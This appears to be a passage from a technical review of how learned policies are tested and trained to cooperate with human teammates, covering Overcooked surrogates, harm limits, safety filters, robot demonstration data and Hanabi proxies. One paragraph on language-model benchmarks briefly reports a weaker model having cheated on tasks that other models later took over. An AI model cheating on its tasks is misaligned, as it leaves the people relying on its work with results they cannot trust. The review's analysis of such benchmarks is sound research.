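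| Compliance | Chance of stepping aside when the cooks bump into each other | 0 to 1 |
| Rationality | How strongly the model prefers the shortest path | 1 to 20 |

The fitted chance of pausing averaged 0.6, so the model moves on only 40% of steps and takes 25 steps on average to walk ten squares. The rationality setting determines how often the model errs, through the Boltzmann rule described earlier. If a wrong turn adds one step, the model is about 2.7 times as likely to take the right turn as the wrong one when rationality is 1, and it almost never takes the wrong one when rationality is 20. A separate setting adds completely random actions, but the researchers left it at zero for these teammates.

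They ran the tests on the hand-written model and on the best clone in each of four new kitchens. Average reward is the score with a mixed group of 20 other partners.

| Player | Unusual states | Unusual teammates | Memory | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written model, most capable settings | 86% | 95% | 75% | – |
| Hand-written model, fitted to people | 81% | 74% | 53% | 77.7 |
| Best clone | 21% | 45% | 29% | 71.8 |

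The fitted model earned only 8% more reward than the clone but passed almost four times as many of the tests with unusual states. This is the paper's clearest evidence that average reward can hide a weakness.

The main advantage of writing a teammate by hand is that the model plans from whatever situation it is in, so it can handle a cluttered counter that no recording contains. A researcher can also make it slower or less cooperative by changing one number. A clone can be built without anyone writing down how people cook, and it can pick up habits that a designer would overlook, but it cannot plan in unfamiliar situations.

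The hand-written model's high scores are less convincing as evidence that it resembles people, because the same team wrote the model and the tests, and both are based on the idea that a cook should see which job needs doing and do it. The paper gives no human scores on the tests for comparison. Fitting the settings to recordings also produced teammates that were rather similar to one another, so the researchers created most of the variety by hand and checked that the resulting teammates still seemed human by playing with them.

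The model scored 75% on the memory tests, which is odd because it has almost no memory. It only detects when it has been stuck for a while, and then moves at random. A cook that always does the most urgent job will take over from an absent partner without detecting that the partner is absent. A policy can therefore pass some of these tests by never relying on anyone, which may be safe but doesn't involve recognising a teammate.

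### What improved the trained policies

The policies trained by reinforcement learning had memory, in the form of recurrent neural networks, but none scored above 65%. Knott and colleagues tried to improve them by changing the starting points and teammates in training games.

Starting games from situations in recorded human play raised test scores in all but one of the main comparisons. Average reward stayed flat for policies trained with clones and fell for those trained with the hand-written model. Someone choosing by average reward would have rejected a change that made the policies more robust. Varied starts also helped Gessler and colleagues' AI partners, so the benefit isn't limited to these tests. But in one kitchen, Center Pots, varied starts made policies trained with the hand-written model worse with unusual teammates.

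Neither measure is enough to choose a policy. If a change cuts failures from 60% to 40% in a situation that arises once in 100 games, it prevents a failure in one game in 500. That may not be worth a 5% loss of reward in all the others, but it probably is if each of those failures injures someone.

Training with a population of 20 clones beat training with the single best clone, both on the tests and on average reward. The clones had all learned from the same recordings and differed only in their random starting points. But training with a population of hand-written models typically matched or did worse than training with the single model fitted to people.

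Knott and colleagues suggest that the hand-written teammates differed too much for the policy to learn to work with them all. To check, they trained a separate policy with each of the 20 teammates, and the results varied widely. They take this as support for their explanation. They think a larger network and longer training might help, but still call the result surprising.

The evidence that too much variety is harmful is weak. The check used only one kitchen, which wasn't among the four in the main experiment. It shows that some of the teammates were poor training partners, and a few of those could make a population worse even if variety itself did no harm. The single model was also the best fit to human play, whereas the researchers chose the others for variety, so the comparison changed both realism and variety. Every measure also rose slowly as the population grew, up to 500 models.

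Policies trained with a mixture of ten clones and ten hand-written models passed about as many tests as those trained with 20 clones, and earned a higher average reward. But the partners used to measure reward were the same kind of mixture, and the whole gain came from one kitchen, Bottleneck, where a narrow corridor lets only one cook through at a time.

The clones were generally better training partners than the hand-written models, despite their very poor test scores. A teammate can evidently be useful in training even if it cannot cope with unusual situations itself. Strouse and colleagues similarly found half-trained partners useful in training.

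### Why the worst possible teammate is a poor test

A researcher could train an adversarial teammate, whose reward rises when the policy's falls, instead of writing tests one by one. This is a good way to find weaknesses in competitive games, but in Overcooked the adversary can block the delivery point by standing there. No soup gets served, so the policy scores zero however well it plays.

Lauffer and colleagues have since shown that testing with an unrestricted adversary can hide differences between policies. In one of their games, two players earn reward by collecting coins of the same colour. Seven policies, trained in different ways, all scored exactly 0.0 with an unrestricted adversary, which collected no coins. When the adversary could play only in ways that would make sense with some partner, a policy trained by self-play scored 0.16 and one trained with a method meant to make it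 robust scored 0.84.

Low scores between different policies can come from sabotage rather than from different styles of play. Two methods for producing varied teammates search for policies that score well with their own copies and badly with other policies. In one Overcooked kitchen, the resulting policies scored 220 and 240 with their own copies and about 2 or less with other policies, because players stood in front of the plate dispenser to stop their partners from finishing a dish.

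The objection also applies to many kinds of harm. In TanksWorld, an unrestricted adversary could drive into every shot, so only a policy that never fires would pass. The objection is weaker when a machine can prevent the harm whatever the person does. If a robot arm can always stop before it touches anyone, a person who tries to get hit is a fair test of whether it does.

Researchers can also set disruptions in advance. In HRIBench, the robot-arm benchmark described earlier, Liu and colleagues generate the simulated person's interruptions independently of the policy and use the same ones for every model. This simulated person can disrupt the robot but can't respond to everything it tries.

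### Two tests that count harm

In the Overcooked tests, a policy passes or fails at a cooking task, and failure causes no physical harm. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of software testing in robotics, describes safety testing as making sure that a system does not injure people or damage property under defined conditions. It adds that such tests often lack strict universal rules, so testers have to set rules for each case.

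In *HABIT*, Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) set such rules for robots working beside people. A trial succeeds only if, at every stage, the robot handles the object correctly, follows the agreed order of work, and touches neither the person nor anything the person is holding. They chose two of their tasks so that the robot would have to give way two or three times per trial, which makes a collision much more likely to appear than in a random sample of work. They also examined the types of failure separately, because a single success rate counts a dropped can and a blow to the arm as equal failures.

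This example illustrates two possible tests for a team with bystanders. A learned policy drives a heavy trolley through a warehouse while a human guide walks ahead of it and visitors cross their path.

1. **The blocked door.** The guide stops in a doorway to talk to a visitor and stays there. Another door leads to the same loading bay but adds 20 seconds. The delivery counts if the trolley arrives within two minutes. Separately, the tester counts every contact with the guide and with the visitor, and records the trolley's speed at each.
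2. **The careless guide.** The guide waves the trolley round a series of blind corners. In one version, the guide always looks first. In the other, the guide waves without looking, and twice the trolley has to stop for someone. At the last corner, the trolley's sensors show the same scene in both versions, but a visitor is standing just out of sight of the careless guide's trolley. The time limit is 60 seconds with the careful guide, which leaves no time to stop and check, and 90 seconds with the careless one. The tester counts deliveries and contacts as before.

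The first test needs no memory because the blocked door is visible. In the second test, a policy that always trusts the guide's wave hits the visitor. A policy that moves slowly round every corner avoids collisions but delivers late with the careful guide. Counting collisions and late deliveries separately lets the warehouse decide whether that delay is a fault. Surrogates can play both guides. The tester should move the visitor and the trolley's starting point between runs.

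Many runs are needed to show that contact is rare. If the true chance of contact is 6%, a policy will still complete 50 runs without contact about 5% of the time. Song and colleagues used 20 trials for each task and condition, and a policy with a 14% chance of contact would complete that many without contact equally often. These percentages apply only when the awkward situation occurs. If a careless guide and a hidden visitor coincide on one trip in 1,000, a 6% chance of contact means one contact in about 17,000 trips, which random trips would take years to reveal.

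A tester also has to think of a situation before testing it. The survey describes earlier work that treats finding such situations as a search problem, using simulation to look for unexpected human actions that lead to a hazard.

### How newer agents score

Recent suites mostly measure task success, but they vary the teammate more widely. *JaxAHT* (2026) provides hand-written, trained and human-derived teammates for several games. It divides each score by the best known score with that teammate, so that a policy isn't penalised for having a weak partner. A policy that earns 30 points when the best known score is 40 gets 0.75, while one that earns 100 when the best is 200 gets 0.5. The true best score is hard to find, though, and the researchers had to raise their estimate when some policies beat it. No training method came first on all five tasks compared. The headline figure is still an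 average, so it can hide a disastrous result with one teammate.

In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents meant to recognise a new teammate from a long record of play. The agents trained on games with 80 teammates produced by reinforcement learning, then played with four families of hand-written teammates in a newer version of Overcooked. In familiar kitchens, two types of agent averaged 8.1 and 7.4 points, compared with 7.4 for a player that acted at random.

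Even those averages overstate the agents' contribution. In four of the six kitchens, the most capable family of teammates earned 35 to 40 points with the random player, so most of the score was the teammate's own work. With the least capable family, the agents mostly scored zero, and in one kitchen they scored −18.0 and −23.4 where the random player scored 0.0. Scores can be negative because this version of the game deducts points for wrong deliveries. Scores did not rise as the agents saw more of a teammate, and longer histories or larger networks didn't fix the problem. Switching from trained to hand-written teammates is a severe test, and a policy trained with both might do better.

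Language-model agents face similar tests in conversation, where a bad teammate gives wrong information instead of blocking a corridor. *Beyond Perfect Teammates* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 1,000 tasks that required facts from several colleagues, all played by another model. With reliable colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol got 98.7% right and Claude Opus 5 got 96.7%. When one colleague first gave a plausible fact about the wrong place, period or measure, their scores fell to 45.8% and 90.7% respectively. Both stayed above 95% when a colleague missed the first request, so a missing reply is evidently much easier to notice than a confident mistake. Six models also faced a wrong answer, an incomplete one and a missed request in the same task, and the best got only 45.2%.

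*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* tests 18 models with a wider range of difficult teammates. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon with extra reasoning, scored 82.2 out of 100. At default settings, every model lost between 20 and 47 points when a teammate caused a problem. The leading models almost always refused a teammate's unsafe shortcut, but they did worse when nobody pointed out that something was wrong. When they took over work in which a weaker model had cheated, they passed 81% of tasks, compared with 97% when they started the same tasks themselves.

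In one task, a colleague's surgery list puts a patient with a latex allergy fourth, although the unit's rule is that he must go first. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the list and got him moved, while GPT-6 Astra never opened it. In another, a price rise would add £1,677 to an absent colleague's order, and Astra acted but Opus didn't. Both models can do both tasks alone. The benchmark scores the two failures equally, as missed chances to take the initiative.

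## Limiting harm when the teammate's skill is unknown

If a test shows that a policy collides with careless teammates, its designers have to change it, usually without knowing how skilled the next teammate will be. They can train the policy to estimate skill during play, train it with the worst teammates it might plausibly meet, build a limit on harm into its training, or block dangerous actions before the machine carries them out. The line-of-fire example helps to compare these precautions. A shot earns 1 point, and hitting the teammate loses 5. A novice clears the line of fire 60% of the time and an expert 95%.

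### Estimating skill during play

Zhang and colleagues designed their Overcooked policy to cope with partners of different skill. They trained a six-member self-play population across many kitchens and kept an early, a middle and a late checkpoint of each member as partners for the new policy.

The new policy's network summarises the episode so far as a list of numbers, $z_t$. One part of the network uses $z_t$ to choose an action $a_t$. Another part uses $z_t$ and $a_t$ to predict the next state of the kitchen, and training reduces the prediction loss

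$$L_{\text{pred}} = -\log p(s_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)$$

along with increasing the reward. The policy's own action is an input, so much of what remains to predict is the partner's action. If the partner is standing at a pot with an onion, for instance, the network can only predict the pot's contents by predicting whether the partner will drop the onion in. Policies trained without the prediction task worked less well with unfamiliar AI partners.

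The training never labelled any partner as skilled or unskilled. To check whether $z_t$ contained that information anyway, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to predict the partner's training stage from $z_t$. In the policy they examined, the predictions were better than chance and improved as the episode went on. They found no such pattern when they ran the same test on a policy trained only with copies of itself.

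The policy also acted differently with weaker partners. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the policy is carrying an onion, the upper pot holds two of the three onions a soup needs, and the nearer pot holds one. With a late-stage partner, the policy usually drops its onion in the nearer pot and leaves the partner to finish the soup in the upper pot. With an early-stage partner, it tends to walk to the upper pot and finish that soup itself. In all five original kitchens, the policies' choices depended on the partner's stage more than chance would explain.

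In the study with 73 people, each participant played 200 steps with each of six policies in one kitchen. Participants rated the new policy best at adapting to them, and found it less frustrating and less often in their way. When the study's classifier was applied to the human games, the people it classed as late-stage partners reported the most experience with Overcooked on average. The match was loose, perhaps partly because experience is an imperfect measure of skill. The classifier had also learned to recognise weak partners from half-trained networks, and the chess results described earlier suggest that these networks make different mistakes from human beginners.

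The study measured score and ratings, not harm. Its most relevant evidence on harm is an example from Cramped Room, where a policy tended to move away from early-stage partners. Keeping away would be useful if collisions hurt someone, but in this game they only waste time.

*Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) takes another approach to adaptation, training a policy to choose between five or six learned routines and rewarding it for making each routine recognisable and consistent across similar partners. The policy scored higher than three other methods with AI partners at early, intermediate and final stages of training. With 19 human partners, it scored higher than the one other method tested. These results also concern only reward. In four of the five kitchens, training subtracted 20 points whenever the partner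 delivered a soup, cancelling the 20 points the soup earned. This discourages the policy from leaving the work to its partner, but it also removes the reward for helping a partner who is good at delivering.

Even a perfect estimate of skill would not prevent all harm. Suppose the tank's teammate is equally likely to be the novice or the expert. At first the tank should hold its fire, because the teammate clears the line 77.5% of the time on average, and firing raises the expected score only if that rate is above 80%. If the teammate then clears the line once, the chance that it is the expert rises to 61% and the expected clearance rate rises to 81%, so the tank should fire. But 60% of novices would also clear the line once, and the tank's next shot would hit 40% of those. The policy fires even though its estimate is correct, because the expected points outweigh the expected penalty.

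### Training with the worst plausible teammate

Estimating that a teammate is weak also helps little if the policy has never learned to act beside someone at that level. The policy needs to train with teammates that are difficult but plausible. An adversary could find difficult teammates, but an unrestricted one would sabotage the task.

A generative model can provide one. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, built theirs from two networks. The encoder reads a recorded game $\tau$ and summarises how one player behaved as a list of 16 numbers, $z$. The decoder predicts that player's next action $b_t$ from $z$ and the game so far, $\tau_{<t}$. Training increases

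$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \log p(b_t \mid z, \tau_{<t})\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid \tau)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second keeps the encoder's summaries, $q(z \mid \tau)$, close to a standard bell curve, and $\beta$ sets the strength of this constraint. Researchers can then draw a random $z$ from that curve, and the decoder will play as a new teammate. A $z$ halfway between those of a fast cook and a slow one might produce a cook of medium speed, even if nobody recorded one. Liang and colleagues describe $z$ as covering skill, style and reaction speed together, so it has no separate setting for skill.

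They trained policies with these generated teammates and tested them with 80 people, about half of whom were new to Overcooked. The tests used two kitchens, Counter Circuit and Multi-Strategy Counter. The second adds tomatoes, and a wrong ingredient can ruin a soup. The table shows average scores for 60-second games. The maximum-entropy population is a set of self-play policies trained to behave in varied ways.

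| Training partners | Counter Circuit | Multi-Strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play population | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| Generative model of that population | 57.9 | 65.4 |
| Maximum-entropy population | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| Generative model of that population | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| Human clone | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| Generative model of human games | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| Maximum-entropy model adjusted with human games | 91.1 | 93.1 |

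Training with a model of an artificial population usually worked better than training with the population directly. The clone-trained policy beat Fictitious Co-Play in both kitchens. Strouse and colleagues found the reverse, but their population had 96 partners and this one had 24. In the tomato kitchen, the clone-trained policy also beat every policy trained directly with an artificial population. The adjusted model's lead over the clone in that kitchen was not statistically significant.

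To make that adjustment, Liang and colleagues retrained the decoder on human games, averaged the recorded players' values of $z$, and sampled new teammates near that average. This makes typical people more common in training, but it could make very weak ones rarer. The range of teammates the model can generate also depends on the variety of games it learned from. One artificial population never made tomato soup, so neither did the teammates generated from it, and the resulting policy scored only 34.7 in the tomato kitchen. For the same reason, a model trained only on competent players would probably not generate a very clumsy one.

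*Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) added an adversary that chooses $z$. The decoder is frozen, so the adversary can pick from the teammates the model can produce but can't train them to sabotage the game.

The choice of teammate depends on the adversary's goal. If it looks for the teammate with whom the policy scores worst, it tends to pick one who does nothing. The researchers instead had it maximise regret, which they define as

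$$\text{Regret} = U(\pi_z, \pi_z) - U(\pi_A, \pi_z)$$

where $\pi_z$ is the generated teammate and $\pi_A$ the learned policy. Regret is high when the teammate does well with a copy of itself but badly with the policy. These invented scores show the difference:

| Teammate | Score with its own copy | Score with the policy | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands in a corner | 0 | 60 | −60 |
| Slow beginner | 50 | 70 | −20 |
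| Expert with unfamiliar habits | 200 | 120 | 80 |

An adversary that minimises the score picks the teammate in the corner, which mostly trains the policy to cook alone. An adversary that maximises regret picks the expert, then switches to another teammate once the policy has learned to work with the expert. Both patterns appeared in experiments. The score-minimising adversary mostly stayed with one kind of low-scoring teammate, including one that stood still in a corner, and the policy trained that way did worse with a held-out human clone.

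In a study with 40 people, the regret-trained policy scored 38% higher than the previous best method in Multi-Strategy Counter. The two did not differ significantly in Counter Circuit, perhaps because both were close to the best possible score. The gain is large but less certain than the reported statistics imply. One comparison has a p-value of about $10^{-180}$, which is hard to get from 40 people who each played one round with each policy, so the test may have treated many observations from the same person as independent.

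Like the study by Liang and colleagues, this one measured score and people's ratings but not harm. Regret is also a poor guide to which teammates are most likely to get hurt. Scores in this game can't fall below zero, so regret can't exceed what the teammate scores with a copy of itself. A beginner who scores 20 points that way can produce at most 20 points of regret, however much the policy harms them. Maximising regret therefore pushes the adversary more towards capable teammates with unfamiliar conventions than towards unskilled ones.

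A version for safety could use harm instead:

$$H(\pi_A, h) - H(\pi_h, h)$$

where $\pi_h$ is a policy trained with teammate $h$. This is the mismatch part of the extra harm calculated earlier. The adversary would then look for teammates whom the policy hurts but a better-prepared policy would spare. It would ignore a driver who crashes whatever anyone does. The difficulty is cost, because each new teammate would need its own trained policy for comparison. Chaudhary and colleagues avoid this expense by using the teammate's score with its own copy, but two novices who play together may hurt each other often, so their harm would be a poor benchmark.

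### Putting a limit on harm

A policy trained with weak teammates may still hit them if doing so increases its expected reward. Designers can discourage this by changing the objective. Let $U$ be the points earned before any penalty, $H$ the expected harm and $h$ a teammate drawn from the population.

With a fixed penalty $c$ for each unit of harm, training looks for the policy that achieves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_h\big[U(\pi, h) - c\,H(\pi, h)\big]$$

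Raising the penalty gradually, as the TanksWorld researchers did, can make learning easier but leads to the same final objective.

With a limit $d$ on expected harm, the objective becomes

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_h\big[U(\pi, h)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_h\big[H(\pi, h)\big] \le d$$

This is the cost budget described earlier. *Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models* (2025) calls such a problem a constrained Markov decision process.

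A stricter rule applies the limit to every teammate in a set $\mathcal{H}$, such as a range of surrogates with different skill:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_h\big[U(\pi, h)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{h \in \mathcal{H}} H(\pi, h) \le d$$

*Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024) uses a constraint of the same form to limit the worst-case cost over a set of possible transition functions. This form also applies to teamwork because the policy faces a different transition function with each fixed teammate.

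Suppose half of the tank's teammates are novices and half are experts. The penalty is 5 points per hit, and each limit allows hits on up to 10% of chances to fire. Under the limits, a shot earns 1 point with no penalty, so the policy fires as often as the limit allows.

| Rule | Fires beside novice | Fires beside expert | Hits novice | Hits expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy cannot tell them apart** | | | | |
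| Fixed penalty | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Limit on expected harm | 44% | 44% | 18% | 2% |
| Limit at every skill level | 25% | 25% | 10% | 1% |
| **Policy can tell them apart** | | | | |
| Fixed penalty | 0% | 100% | 0% | 5% |
| Limit on expected harm | 38% | 100% | 15% | 5% |
| Limit at every skill level | 25% | 100% | 10% | 5% |

If the policy that can't tell its teammates apart always fired, it would hit the novice on 40% of its chances to fire and the expert on 5%, an average of 22.5%. Firing on 44% of chances would bring the average down to 10%, but the policy would still hit the novice on 18%, well over the limit, because the expert's low rate pulls the average down. To keep the novice's rate at 10%, the policy can fire on only 25% of chances.

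The fixed penalty looks safest in this table, but that depends on the numbers chosen. If the penalty were 4 instead of 5, a shot would earn 0.1 points on average, and the policy that can't tell its teammates apart would always fire and hit the novice 40% of the time. A small misjudgement of the penalty can therefore change the policy's behaviour completely. A limit lets designers state directly how much harm they will accept, but it doesn't discourage harm below that level, so the policy still fires on a quarter of chances when it can identify the novice. Designers could avoid this by combining a limit with a penalty.

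The mix of teammates also matters. If nine in ten are experts and the policy can't tell them apart from novices, always firing hits the teammate on 8.5% of chances on average. This meets the limit on expected harm, and firing is still worthwhile with a penalty of 5 points. Both rules would therefore allow the policy to hit the rare novice 40% of the time. The limit at every skill level still allows it to fire on only 25% of chances. The main argument for this stricter rule is that it protects the few novices when a machine will mostly work with competent people.

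The rule still depends on which teammates the designer includes. A limit that holds for everyone from $p = 0.6$ upwards does not cover someone who clears the line 40% of the time. If the policy fires on 25% of chances, it would hit this person on 15% of all chances. The set can also be too broad. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2020) explains a common simplifying assumption under which the worst transition can be chosen separately at every step. In a team, this allows for a teammate who is quick whenever speed causes trouble and slow whenever slowness does. Few real people behave this way, and a policy prepared for such a teammate would be needlessly cautious with an ordinary novice.

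Designers also have to check whether a policy meets the limit using a finite number of trials. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) proposes choosing the policy with the highest return among those that meet its constraints with high probability. Its motivating example is a warehouse robot working beside robots that its designers don't control. To be 95% confident that the tank hits novices on less than 10% of chances, a tester would need 29 chances in a row without a hit, so a policy must be considerably safer than the limit to be likely to pass.

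*Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* also notes that leading methods for working with unfamiliar teammates account only for returns and have no explicit constraints. The formulas concern harm, but the line-of-fire figures are calculations, not experimental evidence that such limits protect unskilled people.

### Blocking unsafe actions

Some dangers are easy to detect without estimating the teammate's skill. For example, a filter could block every shot while the teammate is in the line of fire. The tank would then fire on 60% of its chances beside the novice and 95% beside the expert, and it would hit neither if shots landed instantly. That is better than either limit for a policy that can't tell its teammates apart. But shots take time to land, and a teammate may drive back into the line of fire, so the filter needs to predict where the teammate will be when the shot lands.

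Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested a filter for robots that carry a load together. At each step, the robots' policies propose a combined action $a$, and the filter finds the closest safe action:

$$a_{\text{exec}} = \arg\min_{\tilde a}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \tilde a - a \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x)\,\tilde a \ge c(x)$$

Here $x$ is the physical situation, and $C(x)$ and $c(x)$ express the safety rules, such as staying clear of a wall. If a robot's planned action would move it 50 centimetres towards a wall and only 30 are safe, the filter limits the move to 30. When the load connects several robots, the filter may have to change all of their actions.

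The researchers simulated three carriers in nine settings, including narrow gates, corridors and a maze. They compared unfiltered policies, the same learning method with the filter added, and their full method.

| Measure | No filter | Filter added | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful trials | 67.3% | 59.3% | 71.0% |
| Steps with a collision, per 1,000 | 127.5 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Trials with a dropped load | 16.0% | 37.4% | 20.8% |

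Adding the filter cut collisions by 98.5% but more than doubled the number of dropped loads. A heavy load can injure anyone beneath it, so a tester who counted only collisions would have missed a serious new risk. The full method recovered the successes lost when the filter was added, but the robots still dropped the load more often than without the filter.

Part of the problem is that a filter that corrects every unsafe proposal during training also prevents the collisions that would discourage the policy from making such proposals. During training, the full method uses a softened version of the filter when forming proposals, so the policies learn to avoid unsafe ones. It also brings each robot's learning closer to what would improve the team as a whole. With both changes, the share of unsafe proposals fell from 24.2% to 14.2%. The robots still use the exact filter when they move.

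This is direct evidence about harm, but all three carriers in the simulations were learned robot policies, not humans or models of humans. A person took part only in small physical trials, carrying objects with two humanoid robots. In the trials with detailed measurements, the closest approach to an obstacle averaged between 9 and 10 centimetres. Li and colleagues did not run the same trials without the filter, so the trials show that the system can work with a person but not that the filter made it safer.

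Safety is also harder to ensure when one of the carriers is a person. In simulation, the filter can adjust all three carriers, but with a person it treats their measured movement as fixed and adjusts only the robots. If the person suddenly steps sideways, there may be no robot action that satisfies every rule. The filter guarantees safety only when such an action exists and its prediction of the next step is accurate enough. An unskilled carrier could make both conditions less likely to hold, but the experiments didn't vary the carriers' skill.

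### Training on human interference

A filter enforces written rules, but demonstrations can also teach a robot when to give way. Song and colleagues' HABIT dataset contains 10,563 demonstration episodes, about 164 hours, of a two-armed robot working with a person in view. An operator controlled the robot while a second person shared its workspace and varied their speed from one episode to the next.

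In an early version of a waste-sorting task, having a person in the recordings was not enough to make the policy safe, because the operator's response to the person also mattered. When operators stopped the robot's arms as the person reached in, the policy trained on these recordings often hit the person. When operators pulled the arms back instead, the policy learned to avoid the person.

Song and colleagues used imitation learning, not reinforcement learning, to train two robot-control models on HABIT, and compared them with versions trained on demonstrations of the same tasks without a person present. HABIT training substantially reduced collisions for both models. The researchers also checked recordings of two tasks to see how the robot responded when the person's arm entered the space where it was working. With one model, the robot pulled back all 92 times, although a robot that failed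 to pull back about 3% of the time could produce the same result. With the other, it pulled back in 89% of 47 cases on one task and 95% of 63 on the other. The researchers stopped counting in a trial once the robot had failed, so these figures exclude its behaviour after a failure.

In another test, two people stood side by side and mostly took turns, whereas the training data had shown only one person at a time. The better model avoided a collision in 44 of 46 conflicts. Both collisions happened when the two people moved at the same time.

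These experiments count contact with real people, so they are better evidence about harm than the Overcooked studies. They are weaker evidence about skill, because the person followed a planned sequence of movements and the experiments didn't compare experienced participants with beginners. The robot learned to react to an arm in its way regardless of why the arm was there, which should also help with a clumsy teammate. But a beginner might do something that isn't in the recordings, such as dropping an object onto the robot's arm.

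Simulated people can supply training examples that would be dangerous to record. *MobileH2R* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a mobile robot to take objects from people, using more than 100,000 simulated scenes in which the person reacts as the robot approaches. A planner with access to the person's future movements produced the demonstrations. It avoided both the person's current position and where they were about to be, and stopped the robot in front of them, where they could see it. The improved demonstrations cut collisions by about a third and raised the success rate. Like HABIT, the study gives evidence about harm but doesn't isolate the effect of the person's skill.

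### The cost of caution

A policy can avoid harming a weak teammate by doing very little, but it may then do just as little beside a strong one. In the table of harm limits, a policy that can't tell its teammates apart has to pass up 75% of its chances to fire beside the expert, because it must keep harm to a weaker teammate within the limit. Firing every time beside the expert would keep the harm rate at 5%, half the permitted level.

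HABIT shows how caution can become a fault when the situation changes. In one task, the robot waits for a person to point at a container and then puts bread in it. Song and colleagues varied the delay before the person pointed so that the robot would learn to wait, and it could wait up to four minutes. When they tested the robot with no person present and gave it the container's number in words, it still waited for someone to point. Training on both HABIT and recordings without people solved the problem. The resulting policy also did better with a person present than policies trained on either kind of data alone.

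The mixture worked partly because the robot could detect whether anyone was there. Skill is harder to detect, and a cautious policy may never reveal it. If teammates move only when the tank is about to fire, a tank that always holds its fire gets no evidence about which of them would have moved, so it treats an expert as a possible novice for the whole battle.

The tank could test the teammate harmlessly by aiming without firing and watching whether the teammate clears the line of fire. If the teammate is equally likely to be a novice or an expert, five clearances in a row would raise the chance that they are an expert to about 91%. A novice would manage this only 8% of the time. The test takes a little time, and it would work well with a surrogate whose behaviour is fixed. But a person might notice that the tank keeps aiming without firing and stop bothering to move, and the tank would then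 mistake an expert for a novice.

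## Whether results with surrogates hold for real people

The tank's trick of aiming without firing would pass a test with fixed surrogates but might fail with people. Many of the results described so far also come from surrogates, so it matters which would still hold with human teammates.

### Three standards

A surrogate can match people in three ways:

1. It predicts what people did in recorded situations.
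2. It scores about as much as people do, usually when it plays with a copy of itself.
3. It ranks learned policies as human teammates would.

Write $\hat\pi_H$ for the surrogate and $\pi_H$ for a person, as before. The second standard requires $U(\hat\pi_H, \hat\pi_H) \approx U(\pi_H, \pi_H)$. The third requires that, for any two learned policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ under test,

$$U(\pi_1, \hat\pi_H) > U(\pi_2, \hat\pi_H) \quad \text{exactly when} \quad U(\pi_1, \pi_H) > U(\pi_2, \pi_H)$$

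Someone choosing between policies needs the third standard. The first two can't guarantee it because they don't involve the learned policies at all.

Suppose warehouse workers freeze when a heavy load comes within a metre of them. Their colleagues rarely come that close, so this happens in one recorded step in 1,000. A surrogate that keeps walking at those moments, but is otherwise perfect, predicts 99.9% of actions and moves as many boxes as a person. A tester then uses it to compare two trolley policies, with these invented results per shift:

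| Policy | Deliveries with surrogate | Deliveries with person | Contacts with surrogate | Contacts with person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its distance | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Passes close by | 12 | 8 | 0 | 3 |

The test with the surrogate favours the wrong policy and misses every contact.

A surrogate that ranks policies correctly can still give the wrong harm rates. Suppose a warehouse robot hits real people on 8% of trips under one policy and 4% under another. The surrogate steps aside faster than people do, so the rates measured with it are 0.8% and 0.4%. The ranking is still correct, but if the warehouse allows contact on up to 1% of trips, both policies would pass the test with the surrogate and then exceed the limit with real people. The only way to validate a harm rate measured with a surrogate is to compare it with the rate for real people, separately for each policy and skill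 level.

### The Hanabi challenge

In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built human surrogates for the card game Hanabi and checked them unusually thoroughly. They collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live. All players followed the H-Group conventions, a documented collection of strategies that people learn and combine.

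The researchers first cloned the players, using a network with memory. The clones played badly with copies of themselves. They lost all three lives, which brings the score to zero, in 11% to 18% of two-player games and 66% to 76% of three-player games. The researchers then improved them by human-regularised training. Each policy started as a copy of its clone and continued with self-play, which reduced the loss

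$$L(\theta) = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{RL}}(\theta) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{clone}}(\cdot \mid \tau)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \tau)\big)$$

$\tau$ is everything the player has observed and done so far, and $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, which falls as the policy earns more reward. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the clone's. If the clone gives one move a probability of 80% and another 20%, a policy that gives each 50% has a divergence of 0.19, and a policy that gives them 20% and 80% has a divergence of 0.83. The weight $\lambda$ was between 0.1 and 0.3 for the finished surrogates, which the researchers call human proxies.

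There are four proxies, two for two-player games and two for three-player games. When playing with copies of themselves, the two-player proxies averaged 22.55 and 22.97 points, close to the human average of 23.09. The three-player proxies averaged 20.88 and 21.21, compared with 22.94 for people. None of the four scored zero in more than 0.34% of games.

Higher scores could mean that the proxies had stopped playing like people, so the researchers checked this in several ways:

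- **Predicting moves.** In two-player games kept out of training, the proxies predicted 63% of human moves, compared with 67% for the clones. In three-player games the figures were 44% and 51%. The human move was among a two-player proxy's four most likely moves 95% of the time.
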